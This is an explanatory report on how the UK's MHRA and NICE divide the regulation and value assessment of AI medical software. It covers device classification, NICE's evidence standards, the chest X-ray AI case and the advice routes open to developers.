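# How NICE and the MHRA work together on software and AI as a medical device

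## What the MHRA and NICE each decide about medical AI

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices in the United Kingdom, including medical software that uses artificial intelligence (AI). It judges whether a product is safe and performs as its maker states, and so whether the maker may sell it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on whether a product is worth using, given its effects on patients and its cost compared with current care. This is called health technology assessment.

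Medical device law covers AI software only when the maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The usual term for such software is "AI as a medical device". A program that marks a suspicious shadow on an X-ray is a medical device, but one that draws up the radiology department's rota is not, even if it uses similar techniques.

### The route to market

The governing law is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The regulations are much older than current AI, and the MHRA has supplemented them with guidance on software. In the MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024), the agency confirmed that software with a medical purpose falls under the regulations whether it works alone or alongside another device. To sell such a product in Great Britain, a maker goes through these steps:

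1. The maker writes an intended purpose, which states what the product is for, in which patients, and who uses it.
2. The maker works out the device class, largely from that statement. The classes run from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest).
3. The maker gathers evidence of safety and performance, and runs a quality management system that keeps a record of who decided what during development.
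4. For most Class I products, the maker then declares that the product meets the rules. For Class IIa and above, an approved body, which is an organisation that the MHRA designates for this work, must check the product first.
5. The maker applies the UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark. The European Union's CE mark also gives access to the market, under what the MHRA described in 2024 as a transitional arrangement.
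6. The maker registers the product with the MHRA and puts it on sale. From then on it must monitor the product in use and report safety incidents to the agency.

The MHRA does not license most devices at any of these steps. For medicines, a company applies to the MHRA, whose assessors examine the file and decide whether to grant a marketing authorisation. With devices, the agency oversees the approved bodies, keeps the register, receives incident reports and enforces the law. Through registration, the MHRA learns that a product exists and who is responsible for it. Registration does not mean the agency has tested the product, so "MHRA-approved" is usually a misleading description of an AI tool.

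Much therefore depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for. Some programs for reading chest X-rays sort the queue so that a radiologist sees urgent images first, some point out abnormalities, and some also suggest a diagnosis. The stated purpose also limits how the product may be used after sale, so a hospital may not let software report images on its own unless the software is approved for autonomous diagnosis.

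Regulation is weakest in the lowest risk class, where no independent body checks a product before sale. In 2024 the MHRA acknowledged that many AI products were in this class and said its reforms, which include a Change Programme for software and AI, would move many of them into higher classes.

### How NICE selects and assesses products

Every device on the market has to meet device law, but NICE looks at only a small selection. A single prioritisation board has chosen NICE's topics since May 2024, and it had made 236 decisions by March 2026. Outsiders can suggest topics, but NICE (2026) reported in a paper on its draft topic-selection manual that only 6% of the health technologies they suggested had gone on to guidance.

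Under that draft, which NICE prepared for public consultation, the board weighs six criteria:

- the effect on budgets
- the effect on services and staff
- the effect on the patients concerned
- the quality of the evidence
- health inequalities
- environmental sustainability.

The criteria carry no fixed scores. Members discuss the trade-offs and vote, and the chair settles a tie.

NICE lists three usual entry conditions for developers: a UKCA or CE mark, a product in tier C (the highest risk tier of NICE's evidence standards framework), and enough evidence to support the product's "value proposition", meaning the improvement over current practice that its maker promises. NICE applies the mark condition more strictly for guidance than for a place on the initial list. In its HealthTech programme manual, NICE (2025) allows a product that still awaits approval into the scope of an assessment,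 but where it assesses products as a class, at least one available product must already have approval.

The same manual links the two bodies' work by barring NICE from writing HealthTech guidance on a use outside the product's intended purpose. A maker who drafts a narrow purpose to make the device checks easier therefore also limits what NICE can recommend later.

NICE's HealthTech programme covers devices, diagnostics and digital tools. It offers three kinds of assessment, depending on how established a product is. Early-use assessments are for promising products with little evidence. Routine-use assessments are for products that have stronger evidence but are not yet standard practice. Existing-use assessments, formerly called late-stage assessments, compare products the NHS already buys to help purchasers choose between them.

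Early use matters most for AI, because new software tends to arrive with few studies. As NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* explains, a committee asks whether it is plausible that the product will meet an unmet need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks in the meantime. It can then reach one of three recommendations:

- the NHS can use the product while further evidence is generated
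- more research is needed first
- the NHS should not use the product.

A product in the first group can draw on core NHS funding only while the evidence in NICE's plan is being collected. The committee should normally list only questions that research can answer within three years.

### What the NHS has to fund

Whether the NHS must pay for a technology that NICE recommends depends on the type of guidance. HealthTech guidance has "no associated funding requirement", according to a 2025 NICE board paper. Technology appraisal guidance, the route that most new medicines take, does have one. The requirement applies automatically to anything recommended in a technology appraisal, including devices, according to a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament.

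| Type of NICE guidance | Typical products | Effect of a positive recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Early-use HealthTech guidance | New devices with limited evidence | The NHS may pay from core funds while evidence is collected, but need not |
| Routine-use HealthTech guidance | Devices with more evidence, not yet standard practice | No duty to fund |
| Existing-use HealthTech guidance | Devices already in NHS use | Informs purchasing, with no duty to fund |
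| Technology appraisal | Most new medicines and a few devices | The NHS must fund the product |

Devices and medicines have the same legal claim to NHS funding if they receive the same kind of NICE guidance, but in practice they rarely do. NICE sends new medicines to technology appraisal unless there is a clear reason not to. Most of the devices it does assess go through the HealthTech programme, and local NHS bodies can decide not to buy a device even if the programme recommends it.

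The duty can greatly increase uptake. According to NICE, use of hybrid closed loop systems, which adjust insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes, rose from 36% to 73% among children and young people after a technology appraisal.

In February 2026 NICE slightly widened access to technology appraisal through the National HealthTech Access Programme. The programme will appraise what NICE calls "a small selection of high-impact technologies", and those that succeed will be funded across the health service. Its first two topics are a capsule sponge test for oesophageal cancer and AI that examines tissue samples for prostate and breast cancer. Companies cannot opt in. NICE's board proposes topics, but NICE stressed in its replies to a 2025 consultation that ministers ultimately decide which technologies take this route. In 2026 NICE can still endorse most AI products without anyone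 having to pay for them.

### Chest X-ray software: on the market, value unknown

NICE's assessment of AI software for chest X-rays shows how much its judgement can differ from the MHRA's. GPs send patients with a persistent cough or similar symptoms for an X-ray, partly to rule out lung cancer. A shortage of radiology staff delays the reports, and software that finds abnormal images or moves them up the queue might shorten the wait.

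In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023), a committee considered 14 products. Eleven were Class IIa devices and three were Class IIb, so none were in Class I, where manufacturers can certify their own devices. The committee had no evidence for ten of the 14 products.

The evidence on the other four was limited. Six studies compared a specialist using the software with a specialist working alone, but did not make clear who had referred the patients. Five more tested the software by itself, which is not how the NHS would use it. All 11 used old images, and only one drew its patients from GP referrals. Patients in hospital or in an emergency department are more likely to have cancer, often at a later stage, when it is easier to see. Software that is accurate for them may be less accurate for a GP's patients, most of whom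 do not have cancer.

The committee also could not establish that the software saved time. Two studies had measured how long it took to read and report an X-ray, and neither suggested that the software made this faster. No study had measured the time to a CT scan or to a diagnosis. The most encouraging result came from a study in which 97% of the X-rays that the software alone classed as normal were normal, compared with 94% for clinicians alone.

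The committee could not tell whether the software was clinically effective or what it would cost the NHS overall. It recommended more research, with access only through company, research or "non-core NHS funding". Hospitals already using the software could continue, but only alongside a clinician's review and within a proper evaluation.

The device checks test a product against its stated purpose. They do not assess whether a hospital that buys it will diagnose cancer sooner, or whether extra false alarms will use up CT scanning capacity, so none of this means that the checks had failed.

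The recommendation still stands, although NICE has since renumbered the guidance and removed Red dot, which is no longer available in the UK, leaving 13 products. In June 2023, three months before NICE published the guidance, the government announced a £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund, with chest X-rays as one focus. The health department and its partners then planned evaluations in the funded hospitals to fill the gaps NICE had identified. In early 2026, ministers referred the topic to the new access programme, "subject to further evidence".

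Some of that evidence came in March 2026 from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English NHS trusts that tested whether it helps to use AI to move abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway for patients referred from primary care, and advised against using the software to order the queue in this setting. The software and the radiology report disagreed on 30.3% of X-rays. Experts who reviewed those disagreements identified findings that called for action in 23.9% of them. The software might therefore still be useful as a second reader, but the trial tested only prioritisation.

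Less than three months later, the government announced £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). By then, the tools had supported the assessment of more than four million patients. A dedicated government grant may well count as non-core funding, which would make the rollout consistent with NICE's wording on money. The rollout is harder to reconcile with the committee's view that the software should not inform clinical care until better evidence exists.

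NICE treats some imaging AI differently. In October 2026, it proposed in draft guidance that the NHS could use five AI tools for reading prostate MRI scans while evidence is collected over two years, according to National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use*.

### The "pro-innovation" approach

Behind this division of labour lies a wider government policy. In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government chose not to propose a general AI law. It set out five principles and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields:

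- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful AI decision.

The MHRA replied in April 2024 that current device law already fits the principles well. For transparency, it cited the duties to label devices and state their purpose. For fairness, it referred manufacturers to international guidance on bias. For accountability, it relied on the legal duties of manufacturers and the bodies that check them. Current law fits the contestability principle least well. Anyone can report a problem with a device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but a safety report does not let a patient contest a particular decision.

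There is a good case for this approach because software that reads X-rays and software that screens loan applications go wrong in different ways, and a specialist regulator is better placed to recognise a dangerous error in its own field. The MHRA also had binding law, risk classes and incident reporting before the white paper appeared. A general statute would have taken years and could have made manufacturers follow two sets of rules for one product.

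Critics object that the approach divides responsibility among many parties, and the chest X-ray case partly supports them. The maker defines the software's purpose, an approved body checks the product, NICE judges its value, the health department funds the rollout, each trust oversees its own use, and a radiologist or radiographer signs the report. Before the NHS began using the software, none of them had to show that it helped patients referred by a GP. Clinical experts told NICE's committee that junior registrars must reach a minimum standard before reporting chest X-rays, but that software had no equivalent benchmark. The committee agreed that a specialised working group should develop one, but did not name a body to set up the group.

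A general AI law would not obviously have closed that gap, because evidence from NHS patients was missing. Clearer responsibility for work that falls between the bodies might have closed it, and the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare devoted a chapter of its September 2026 report to system-wide responsibility. Staff capacity is a more basic constraint. When the MHRA responded to the white paper in 2024, it had the equivalent of about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device and expected to have seven or eight within the year.

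## How NICE's evidence standards follow the MHRA's device classes

The chest X-ray tools reached the market with little of the evidence that NICE's committee later looked for. To tell companies and NHS buyers earlier what evidence is expected, NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) sets out 21 standards for digital products. NICE asks for more evidence for riskier products. Since 2022 it has matched its risk grades to the device classes that the MHRA planned to introduce through its Change Programme, but the MHRA has been slow to introduce them.

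### The Change Programme

The MHRA announced the programme in September 2021 in *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme*, which promised to make device regulation fit for software, including AI. The announcement did not explain how the MHRA would do this, as the law firm CMS noted in *New MHRA roadmap for Software and AI as a medical device*. The MHRA explained how on 17 October 2022 in its *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme roadmap*, which divides the work into eleven packages, eight on medical software in general and three on the extra difficulties of AI.

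| Work package | Problem | Main deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Qualification | Makers are unsure which software counts as a medical device | Guidance on borderline products, on writing an intended purpose and on who counts as the manufacturer |
| 2. Classification | Device classes do not reflect the risk from software | New classification rules in law, and an "airlock" for supervised early use |
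| 3. Premarket requirements | The rules before sale fit software poorly | Updated legal requirements, and guidance on development and studies |
| 4. Post-market | The MHRA receives few incident reports about software, and its procedures struggle with frequent updates | Better detection of incidents, and predetermined change control plans in law |
| 5. Cyber security | Device law takes too little account of security flaws and unsupported software | Security requirements in law, with guidance |
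| 6 to 8 (8 is mobile health and apps) | Other packages absorbed this work | None of their own |
| 9. AI Rigour | Makers are unsure how AI can meet device rules | Good practice principles, and guidance and tools on bias |
| 10. Project Glass Box | Device rules neglect whether people can interpret an AI's output | Guidance on how well people and AI perform together |
| 11. Project Ship of Theseus | Procedures for managing change do not fit adaptive AI | Principles and procedures for AI that changes |

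The packages contain 33 deliverables. Five need secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an existing Act. Most of the others are guidance.

In the roadmap, the MHRA set out a general aim of working with NICE and NHS England to align their requirements and remove duplication, and it listed NICE among the members of a joint advisory service for developers. It named NICE in only one deliverable, the reform of the classification rules. The MHRA promised to bring those rules closer to a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators to which it belongs. It also said it was working with NICE to align the evidence standards framework with the new rules "wherever possible".

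Progress on the roadmap has been uneven. When the MHRA last updated it, in June 2023, one deliverable was marked as complete. This was a set of ten principles of good machine learning practice, which the MHRA had published with the American and Canadian regulators a year before the roadmap. The MHRA had planned first drafts of five more deliverables by the end of 2022, including guidance on intended purposes and on bias. Since the June 2023 update, it has opened the AI Airlock, a scheme for testing AI devices under supervision, and issued guiding principles on predetermined change control plans.

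The legal changes have taken longest. In 2025 the UK government updated the rules on monitoring devices after sale, and it planned new pre-sale rules for 2026, according to its *Implementation of the future regulations*. The MHRA supported the use of change control plans, but they still had no formal place in the 2002 Regulations when it wrote its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*.

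### The evidence standards framework

NICE wrote the framework for both the people who buy digital products for the NHS and the companies that sell them. The first version, from December 2018, did not cover adaptive algorithms, which continue to change after release. NICE began a wider revision in June 2021. Specialists from Birmingham University, Imperial College London and the Turing Institute advised it on adaptive algorithms, and its own team worked closely with the MHRA. The revised framework of August 2022 covered adaptive algorithms, added standards on data practice and environmental sustainability, and aligned its classification with device regulation.

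The framework sorts products into three tiers by intended purpose:

- Tier A products save money or staff time and are unlikely to have a measurable effect on an individual patient's health. One example is an electronic prescribing system that gives no advice about particular patients.
- Tier B products help people to communicate about their health, keep a health diary or find general advice. Messaging apps and mood diaries belong here.
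- Tier C products give information that bears on an individual's care, or provide treatment. NICE designed this tier to contain most regulated medical devices.

NICE used to number the tiers 1, 2, 3a and 3b. In April 2021, it merged 3a and 3b and switched to letters to avoid confusion with CE marking categories.

The framework and device law cover overlapping sets of products. Many products in the framework, such as a general sleep app, are outside the MHRA's remit. Device law also covers software that forms part of a physical device, such as an algorithm inside a scanner, but NICE's framework does not.

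The framework is voluntary, so an NHS body can buy a product without using it. Meeting every standard does not entitle a company to a NICE recommendation or assessment. NICE states in its user guide that the framework is not an entry point to its assessment programmes, although the products NICE assesses are usually in tier C.

### From tier C to a device class

NICE divides tier C into four groups according to what the software's output is for, and it took this division from the IMDRF scheme. The IMDRF also considers how serious the patient's condition is. By crossing the two, NICE arrived at a likely device class for each combination:

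| Group | What the software does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Supplies information for later decisions, with no immediate action | Class I | Class I | Class IIa |
| Drive | Aids diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency, or spots early signs of disease | Class I | Class IIa | Class IIb |
| Diagnose | Detects or diagnoses a condition so that staff can act at once or soon | Class IIa | Class IIb | Class III |
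| Treat | Provides therapy, or guides immediate action to treat or prevent a condition | Class IIa | Class IIb | Class III |

For example, NICE puts software that reads brain scans in acute stroke in the "diagnose" group, provided that doctors use the analysis to make treatment decisions. Acute stroke is a critical condition because a late or wrong decision can lead to death or lasting disability. The software's likely class in the table is therefore III, the highest.

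A different intended purpose would change the class, even if the underlying algorithm were much the same. If the maker states that the software only sorts scans so that specialists see urgent ones first, it appears to belong in the "drive" group, and the class likely falls to IIb. If the software only collects past results for a doctor to review later, it belongs in the "inform" group and the class falls to IIa.

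The line between "drive" and "diagnose" is hard to draw in an emergency. NICE places sorting patients in the "drive" group but excludes any information that triggers immediate or near-term action. An alert about a possible stroke is useful only if somebody acts on it immediately. Two companies with similar products could reasonably read the table differently, and the one that chose "drive" would expect a lower class.

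The table's predictions can be checked against the chest X-ray tools, which have actual regulatory marks. These tools mainly help clinicians find abnormal images or deal with them sooner, so they fit the "drive" group. Suspected lung cancer is at least a serious condition, so the table predicts Class IIa or IIb. All the products in NICE's 2023 assessment were in those two classes, and most were in IIa. The table would not have predicted IIa for tools in the "diagnose" group.

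This agreement provides little evidence about the top of the scale, where the stroke example sits. NICE describes the mapping as "potential" and warns that the class can also depend on who uses the product and how closely professionals oversee it. In the roadmap, the MHRA also acknowledged that the 2002 Regulations do not classify software in proportion to its risk. The table does, so it will differ from the current law in places, and a stroke product on sale today may have a lower class than the one in the table.

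### Reclassification in 2026

The MHRA published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which cover the rules that apply before a device goes on sale, on 8 May 2026. In *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*, the law firm Hill Dickinson expected the draft's new classification rules to move some products into different classes. The MHRA also surveyed companies about the likely costs and benefits.

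Some regulatory specialists worried about how the draft classified software. Patient Safety Learning (2026), relaying a report in the *Health Service Journal*, gave the example of an AI chatbot designed to treat people with severe mental health problems. The draft would put the chatbot in the same category as a walking stick, so its maker could certify its safety without independent scrutiny.

NICE's table would probably put the chatbot in a much higher class, IIb or III, because it provides treatment and a severe mental health problem is at least a serious condition. An approved body would then have to check the product before sale. If ministers keep the draft rule, the framework and the law will disagree most about software that treats patients, where a mistake can harm someone directly. NICE has said it will update the table when the MHRA's regulations change, which in this case would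 mean giving a high-risk product a low class.

Under-classified software was still a problem in September, when the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government on future rules, published its recommendations. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission found that makers declare many of their own AI products to be Class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks. The Commission recommended a classification system that accounts for clinical risk and a device's whole life, with proportionate treatment for low-risk products.

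The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October. Later that month, the MHRA's 2030 strategy still included plans for a "modern, adaptive framework" for AI devices, according to the government announcement *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Five years after the MHRA launched the Change Programme, it was still working on the reform that NICE had prepared for in 2022.

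### Where NICE relies on the MHRA's rules

Several of the 21 standards refer directly to device regulation. Under standard 1, a company shows that its product meets the relevant safety and quality rules, which for a medical device includes having the UKCA or CE mark. NICE does not ask buyers to repeat the safety checks behind the mark, so a buyer who uses the framework relies on those checks being sound.

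Standard 5 concerns data. NICE asks companies to state:

- which datasets they used to train and test the product, and how large these were
- why and how the data was collected
- how they labelled the data and decided what the right answers were
- how well the people in the data reflect the patients who will use the product
- whether any of the data was synthetic.

Companies that use machine learning should also follow the MHRA's good practice principles, the only item the agency had marked as complete in its roadmap. The principles are not law, but NICE gives NHS buyers a reason to ask about them by including them in its framework.

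Under standard 10, the company describes the product's intended purpose and target population. For a regulated device, it can take the target population from the information supplied with the device. The company then estimates how many people are in that population and how many will use the product. These figures are used in the later estimates of benefit and cost.

Claims about value therefore have to stay within the intended purpose. For example, a stroke product's stated purpose might be to help a specialist read scans, while the company's savings estimate assumes that the software will read some scans alone, so the hospital will need fewer specialists. The hospital may not use the product that way, so it would not make those savings. The same applies if the company counts patients the product is not intended for.

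A company that wants to make the larger claim must first widen the device's intended purpose. This requires a new regulatory evaluation and more evidence, and it may put the device in a higher class. NICE also calls for a new evaluation under its own framework if the change moves the product into a different group. The purpose also needs to be clear, because otherwise nobody can tell which patients the evidence should cover. The MHRA has warned makers about "hydra devices", which have many specific purposes and no overall one.

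### Why accuracy is not enough

Standard 14, on effectiveness, applies only to tier C. The evidence that NICE asks for depends on the group:

- **Inform:** real-world evaluations of the product's clinical usefulness, or accuracy studies for diagnostic products.
- **Drive:** at least one high-quality study in a setting relevant to the UK, showing an improvement in something such as accuracy, time to diagnosis or patients' health.
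- **Diagnose:** at least one high-quality study of the product, which may measure its accuracy or its agreement with current practice.
- **Treat:** at least one high-quality study that tests the treatment against a care option reflecting current NHS practice. NICE prefers a randomised trial where this is suitable.

A company cannot work out what evidence it needs from the device class alone. A product that is likely to be Class IIb might drive decisions about a critical condition, or diagnose or treat a serious one, but only a product that treats a condition needs a study that tests an intervention. The severity of the condition also matters, because NICE accepts less uncertainty about performance when a mistake could lead to death or long-term disability.

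For software that drives or makes a diagnosis, NICE warns that test accuracy alone does not show that the software is clinically useful. Stroke software could find every blocked artery and still not help patients if the specialist would have seen the blockage just as quickly, or if the hospital had nobody available to treat it. NICE lets companies show usefulness by combining their accuracy results with existing studies of what happens to patients after a diagnosis, including studies of other technologies.

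That is a sensible compromise for small companies, because trials that follow patients are slow and expensive. But it assumes that clinicians will respond to the software's output as they did to the diagnoses in the older studies, when they may ignore the software or trust it too much. The MHRA raised a similar concern in the roadmap, where it planned guidance stressing that the performance of the "human-AI team" matters as well as the model's. HTN reported that 61% of respondents in research for the National Commission considered device law's current requirements for clinical evidence insufficient.

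Other standards mainly concern the buyer. The company describes current care and how the product would change it (standards 11 to 13). It shows that the product has worked in a UK pilot (standard 15). For AI, the pilot may include a period in "silent mode", when the software processes local patients' data but staff do not use the results. The company also estimates the product's effect on the budget (standard 17) and, if the cost is substantial for the buyer, analyses cost-effectiveness (standard 18).

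NICE relaxes these demands for new products. A company that joins a programme to gather evidence needs to meet only 16 of the 21 standards. NICE removed the other five, which cover effectiveness, real-world evidence, budget impact, cost-effectiveness and scalability, because a company can rarely meet them at that stage. It still assumes that the product has any regulatory approval it needs.

### Waiting for the next revision

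In 2022 NICE expected to review the framework annually and to update it next after the MHRA had implemented the Change Programme. The last update listed for the framework is from August 2022, and some of the text is now out of date. Standard 1 still gives June 2023 as the end date for CE marking, but CE-marked devices remain on sale, and in February 2026 the government opened a consultation on recognising them indefinitely.

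NICE had a good reason to wait before changing the classification, because a version based on draft rules might soon have needed revising again. But it could have corrected the CE marking date, or developed the standards on data and performance, without knowing the final device classes.

The delay matters most for adaptive AI. In 2025 Bahadori and colleagues criticised the framework as a poor fit for tools that learn continuously. The criticism has some merit, even though NICE revised the framework partly to include such tools. A company should present studies of the product itself (standard 14) and agree with the buyer how to track its performance over time (standard 16). This works reasonably well for software that its maker retrains in batches, because somebody can test each version before release. Software that learns from every new patient has no fixed version to study, so a trial's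 results describe a product that has since changed. The MHRA recognised this difficulty in its roadmap, which treated continuous learning as a separate category with "novel challenges".

The Health Innovation Network, which helps the NHS in England to adopt new technology, views the framework more favourably and has proposed it as a model for regulation. The strongest argument for this is NICE's classification, which would keep a chatbot for severe mental illness out of the lowest class. The standards would be harder to turn into law, because many describe what a company "may" provide or should agree with a buyer, and an approved body needs firmer requirements before it can refuse a product. The standards on budgets and cost-effectiveness would also require the MHRA to judge value for money, which is currently the role of NICE and the NHS.

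## Advice to developers, joint for medicines and separate for devices

A company developing a medicine can ask the MHRA and NICE together what evidence they will want, and it can now receive both decisions at almost the same time. Neither option is available to a company developing AI software that counts as a medical device.

### The aligned pathway for medicines

NICE used to aim to publish its guidance on a new medicine within 90 days of the MHRA's marketing authorisation, according to NICE's *What we do*. The MHRA-NICE aligned pathway, which opened on 1 April 2026, closes that gap by starting NICE's work earlier. As NICE (2026) and the MHRA (2026) describe it, the process runs as follows:

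1. At least three years before the expected authorisation, the company registers the medicine on UK PharmaScan, a national database of medicines in development.
2. Between 16 and 20 months before authorisation, NICE confirms when the company should submit its evidence.
3. About eight months before authorisation, NICE begins its assessment. The MHRA's review starts once this is under way, so a company may have to submit to NICE first.
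4. NICE's committee meets and drafts its guidance before the MHRA has decided. Any draft that NICE publishes at this stage states that the final recommendation depends on the licence.
5. NICE publishes its final guidance to coincide with the authorisation.

If the authorisation is delayed, NICE holds back its guidance, according to its *UK licensing and technology appraisals*. The pathway is optional and carries no extra fee. The two bodies share information under data-sharing agreements but decide independently, by their own standards. The MHRA could license a medicine that NICE then rejects as poor value, but the company would learn of the rejection sooner.

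Both bodies expect the pathway to bring medicines to patients three to six months earlier. Closing a 90-day gap accounts for about three months. Any further gain would presumably come from better planning, since companies get a firm timetable and the NHS gets earlier notice of upcoming medicines.

The MHRA and NICE invited companies to try the pathway in October 2025, and 27 signed up. In March 2026, the MHRA's *Patients to get new medicines up to six months sooner* gave June as the expected date of the first guidance. It is unclear whether any appeared that month. Aficamten, a tablet for a condition in which the heart muscle thickens and can obstruct blood flow, provided a clear example at the end of July. The MHRA authorised it on a Wednesday and NICE recommended it the next day, according to The Pharma Letter's *UK approves Cytokinetics’ Myqorzo as NICE backs NHS use in obstructive HCM*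 (2026). There may have been an earlier case, because pharmaphorum's *Cytokinetics' cardiomyopathy drug cleared for NHS use* described the manufacturer as only "one of the first" to benefit.

NICE recommended aficamten at the same time as the MHRA approved it, but the gain was small. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE recommends heart drug aficamten with simultaneous MHRA approval* (2026) reported that NICE said it had produced the guidance two weeks faster than usual. Aficamten may not be a fair test of the pathway, because NICE assessed it by cost comparison. The company had to show only that the drug would cost no more than a similar one already in NHS use, which is easier than meeting the requirements of a full appraisal. Patients also had to wait after the two decisions, because the manufacturer expected to supply the NHS later in the year. NICE has promised to keep evaluating the pathway,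 particularly cases where the two decisions do not coincide.

### Integrated Scientific Advice

Publishing two decisions together is of little use if the company's trial satisfies only one of the two bodies. The MHRA and NICE therefore recommend that companies ask for advice before they settle the design of their main clinical trials, ideally two to five years before authorisation. In 2026 they replaced their joint scientific advice service with Integrated Scientific Advice, which has a single application, meeting, report and fee. NICE says the fees are around 25% lower than those of the old service, or 40% lower for small and medium-sized companies.

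The MHRA's *Medicines* guidance on the service sets out these steps:

1. **Request.** The company checks that its project is suitable and fills in a form. The MHRA recommends asking between five and nine questions, which can cover trial design, real-world evidence or overall strategy.
2. **Contract.** The company receives a contract and a cost estimate within 15 working days. It pays 70% of the fee at the start and the rest at the end.
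3. **Briefing book.** The company submits a document with the background to the product and the questions it wants answered.
4. **Meeting.** Company staff present their plans and discuss them with experts from both bodies, usually for up to two hours. Nobody takes formal minutes, and the company should treat what it hears as preliminary.
5. **Report.** The company receives one written report with the MHRA's regulatory advice and NICE's advice on health technology assessment. It can then ask up to three questions to clarify the recommendations.

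The MHRA gives two deadlines for the report: 80 working days after it accepts the request, and 115 working days after the company submits the request. NICE allows about four weeks for the initial enquiry and up to 18 weeks after the briefing book, a total close to the MHRA's 115 working days. A company would be wise to plan for at least five months.

The two bodies try to agree on topics where their advice could conflict, such as which patients to study and which outcomes to measure. NICE builds on the MHRA's advice and aims to match it, but sometimes cannot because the two have different legal duties. For example, a trial of a cancer drug against a placebo might show the MHRA that the drug shrinks tumours safely, but NICE would want to know whether patients live longer on it than on the treatment the NHS already provides. The report then explains what the difference means for the company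 and sets out its practical options, such as adding a comparison group, following patients for longer, or accepting that NICE will have less certain evidence.

The advice does not bind either body, so a company that follows it may still be refused a licence or a recommendation. But the company learns of any conflict while it can still change the trial.

Integrated Scientific Advice does not cover medical devices, including AI software that the law treats as a device. The exclusion depends on the product, not the technology behind it, so it does not apply to medicines that companies discover with the help of AI.

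### What an AI developer can use instead

The nearest equivalent for AI developers is the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a website that brings together guidance from NICE, the MHRA, the Health Research Authority (which oversees the approval of health research in England) and the Care Quality Commission (which inspects care providers in England). The guidance covers a product from first idea through development and sale to later updates.

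*All developers' guidance*, from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, brings together guides that the MHRA and NICE each write themselves. The MHRA's guide to writing an intended purpose describes a legal requirement and applies to Great Britain, while NICE's guide to writing a value proposition describes good practice and applies to the whole United Kingdom. The intended purpose and the value proposition both state what the product does and who it is for, but the value proposition must also explain why patients or services would be better off than they are now. A separate guide covers how to keep the two consistent.

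The service provides general information and does not comment on individual products. Developers have to decide for themselves whether their software is a medical device and which class it is in, and the MHRA may take action if they get the class wrong. The service tells readers to check the official MHRA pages for an authoritative view of the law. In August 2026, its guides on device status, intended purpose and value propositions were still dated 2023 and 2024. The guide on device status, which also covers risk classes, will need revising if the new classification rules become law.

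A developer who wants an opinion on a particular product can pay for NICE Advice. The AI and Digital Regulations Service suggests it to companies that want help planning their evidence for a NICE evaluation. NICE Advice does not cover regulation. For that, the developer has the MHRA's published guidance on software and AI, which explains how the rules apply to types of product.

Developers can also get support suited to their product through the NHS Innovation Service, an online platform where they can contact the MHRA, health technology assessment bodies, NHS England and others. NHS England's *Building an integrated, rules-based medical technology (medtech) pathway* (2024) called the service a "centralised front door" for new healthcare products.

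| Source of advice | Who provides it | Advice on a specific product | Joint opinion from the MHRA and NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Scientific Advice (medicines only) | MHRA and NICE | Yes | Yes, as far as their duties allow |
| AI and Digital Regulations Service | Four bodies, each writing its own guides | No | No, shared information only |
| NICE Advice | NICE | Yes | No |
| MHRA guidance on software and AI | MHRA | No | No |
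| NHS Innovation Service | Several bodies through one platform | Yes | No, coordinated support from separate bodies |

A determined developer can get much of what Integrated Scientific Advice offers by reading the MHRA's guidance, paying NICE for its opinion and comparing the two. But the developer has to spot any conflict between them without help, and nobody is obliged to resolve it.

The MHRA says its advice can conflict with NICE's on, for example, patient populations and endpoints (the outcomes a study measures). These were also the main weaknesses in the evidence for the chest X-ray tools. A joint meeting before the studies began would probably have raised both points, so the companies would have known what NICE was going to look for. The result might still have been the same, because the companies may not have had the money or the NHS partners to run better studies.

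### Attempts at joint work on devices

The MHRA and NICE have tried to work more closely on devices through the Innovative Devices Access Pathway, a pilot in which they and other bodies supported selected new products. In May 2024, NHS England mentioned the pilot as one of the elements behind a proposed national pathway for medical technology, and said the devolved administrations had made a key contribution.

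The proposed national pathway was less ambitious about joining the MHRA's work to NICE's. NHS England and NICE drew it up with the health department, and focused mainly on what happens after NICE recommends a product, including how the NHS would fund it. They put authorisation and evaluation in separate, successive phases. The closest link between the MHRA and NICE was in the phase before authorisation, where the proposals called for better coordination of early advice and of information about products in development.

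A project on digital mental health technologies dealt with the substance of regulation in more depth. These technologies include apps for anxiety and depression and software that sorts, diagnoses or monitors patients. Some use generative AI. The MHRA led the three-year project in partnership with NICE, starting in May 2023. Wellcome, a charitable foundation that funds health research, paid for it. Hopkin, Branson and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the MHRA or NICE, set out the project's plans in *Building robust, proportionate, and timely approaches to regulation and evaluation*.

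The project covered the whole path that a product takes:

- **Intended purpose.** In the experience of Hopkin and colleagues, many developers of mental health products wrote inadequate statements, or widened what a product did without updating the statement.
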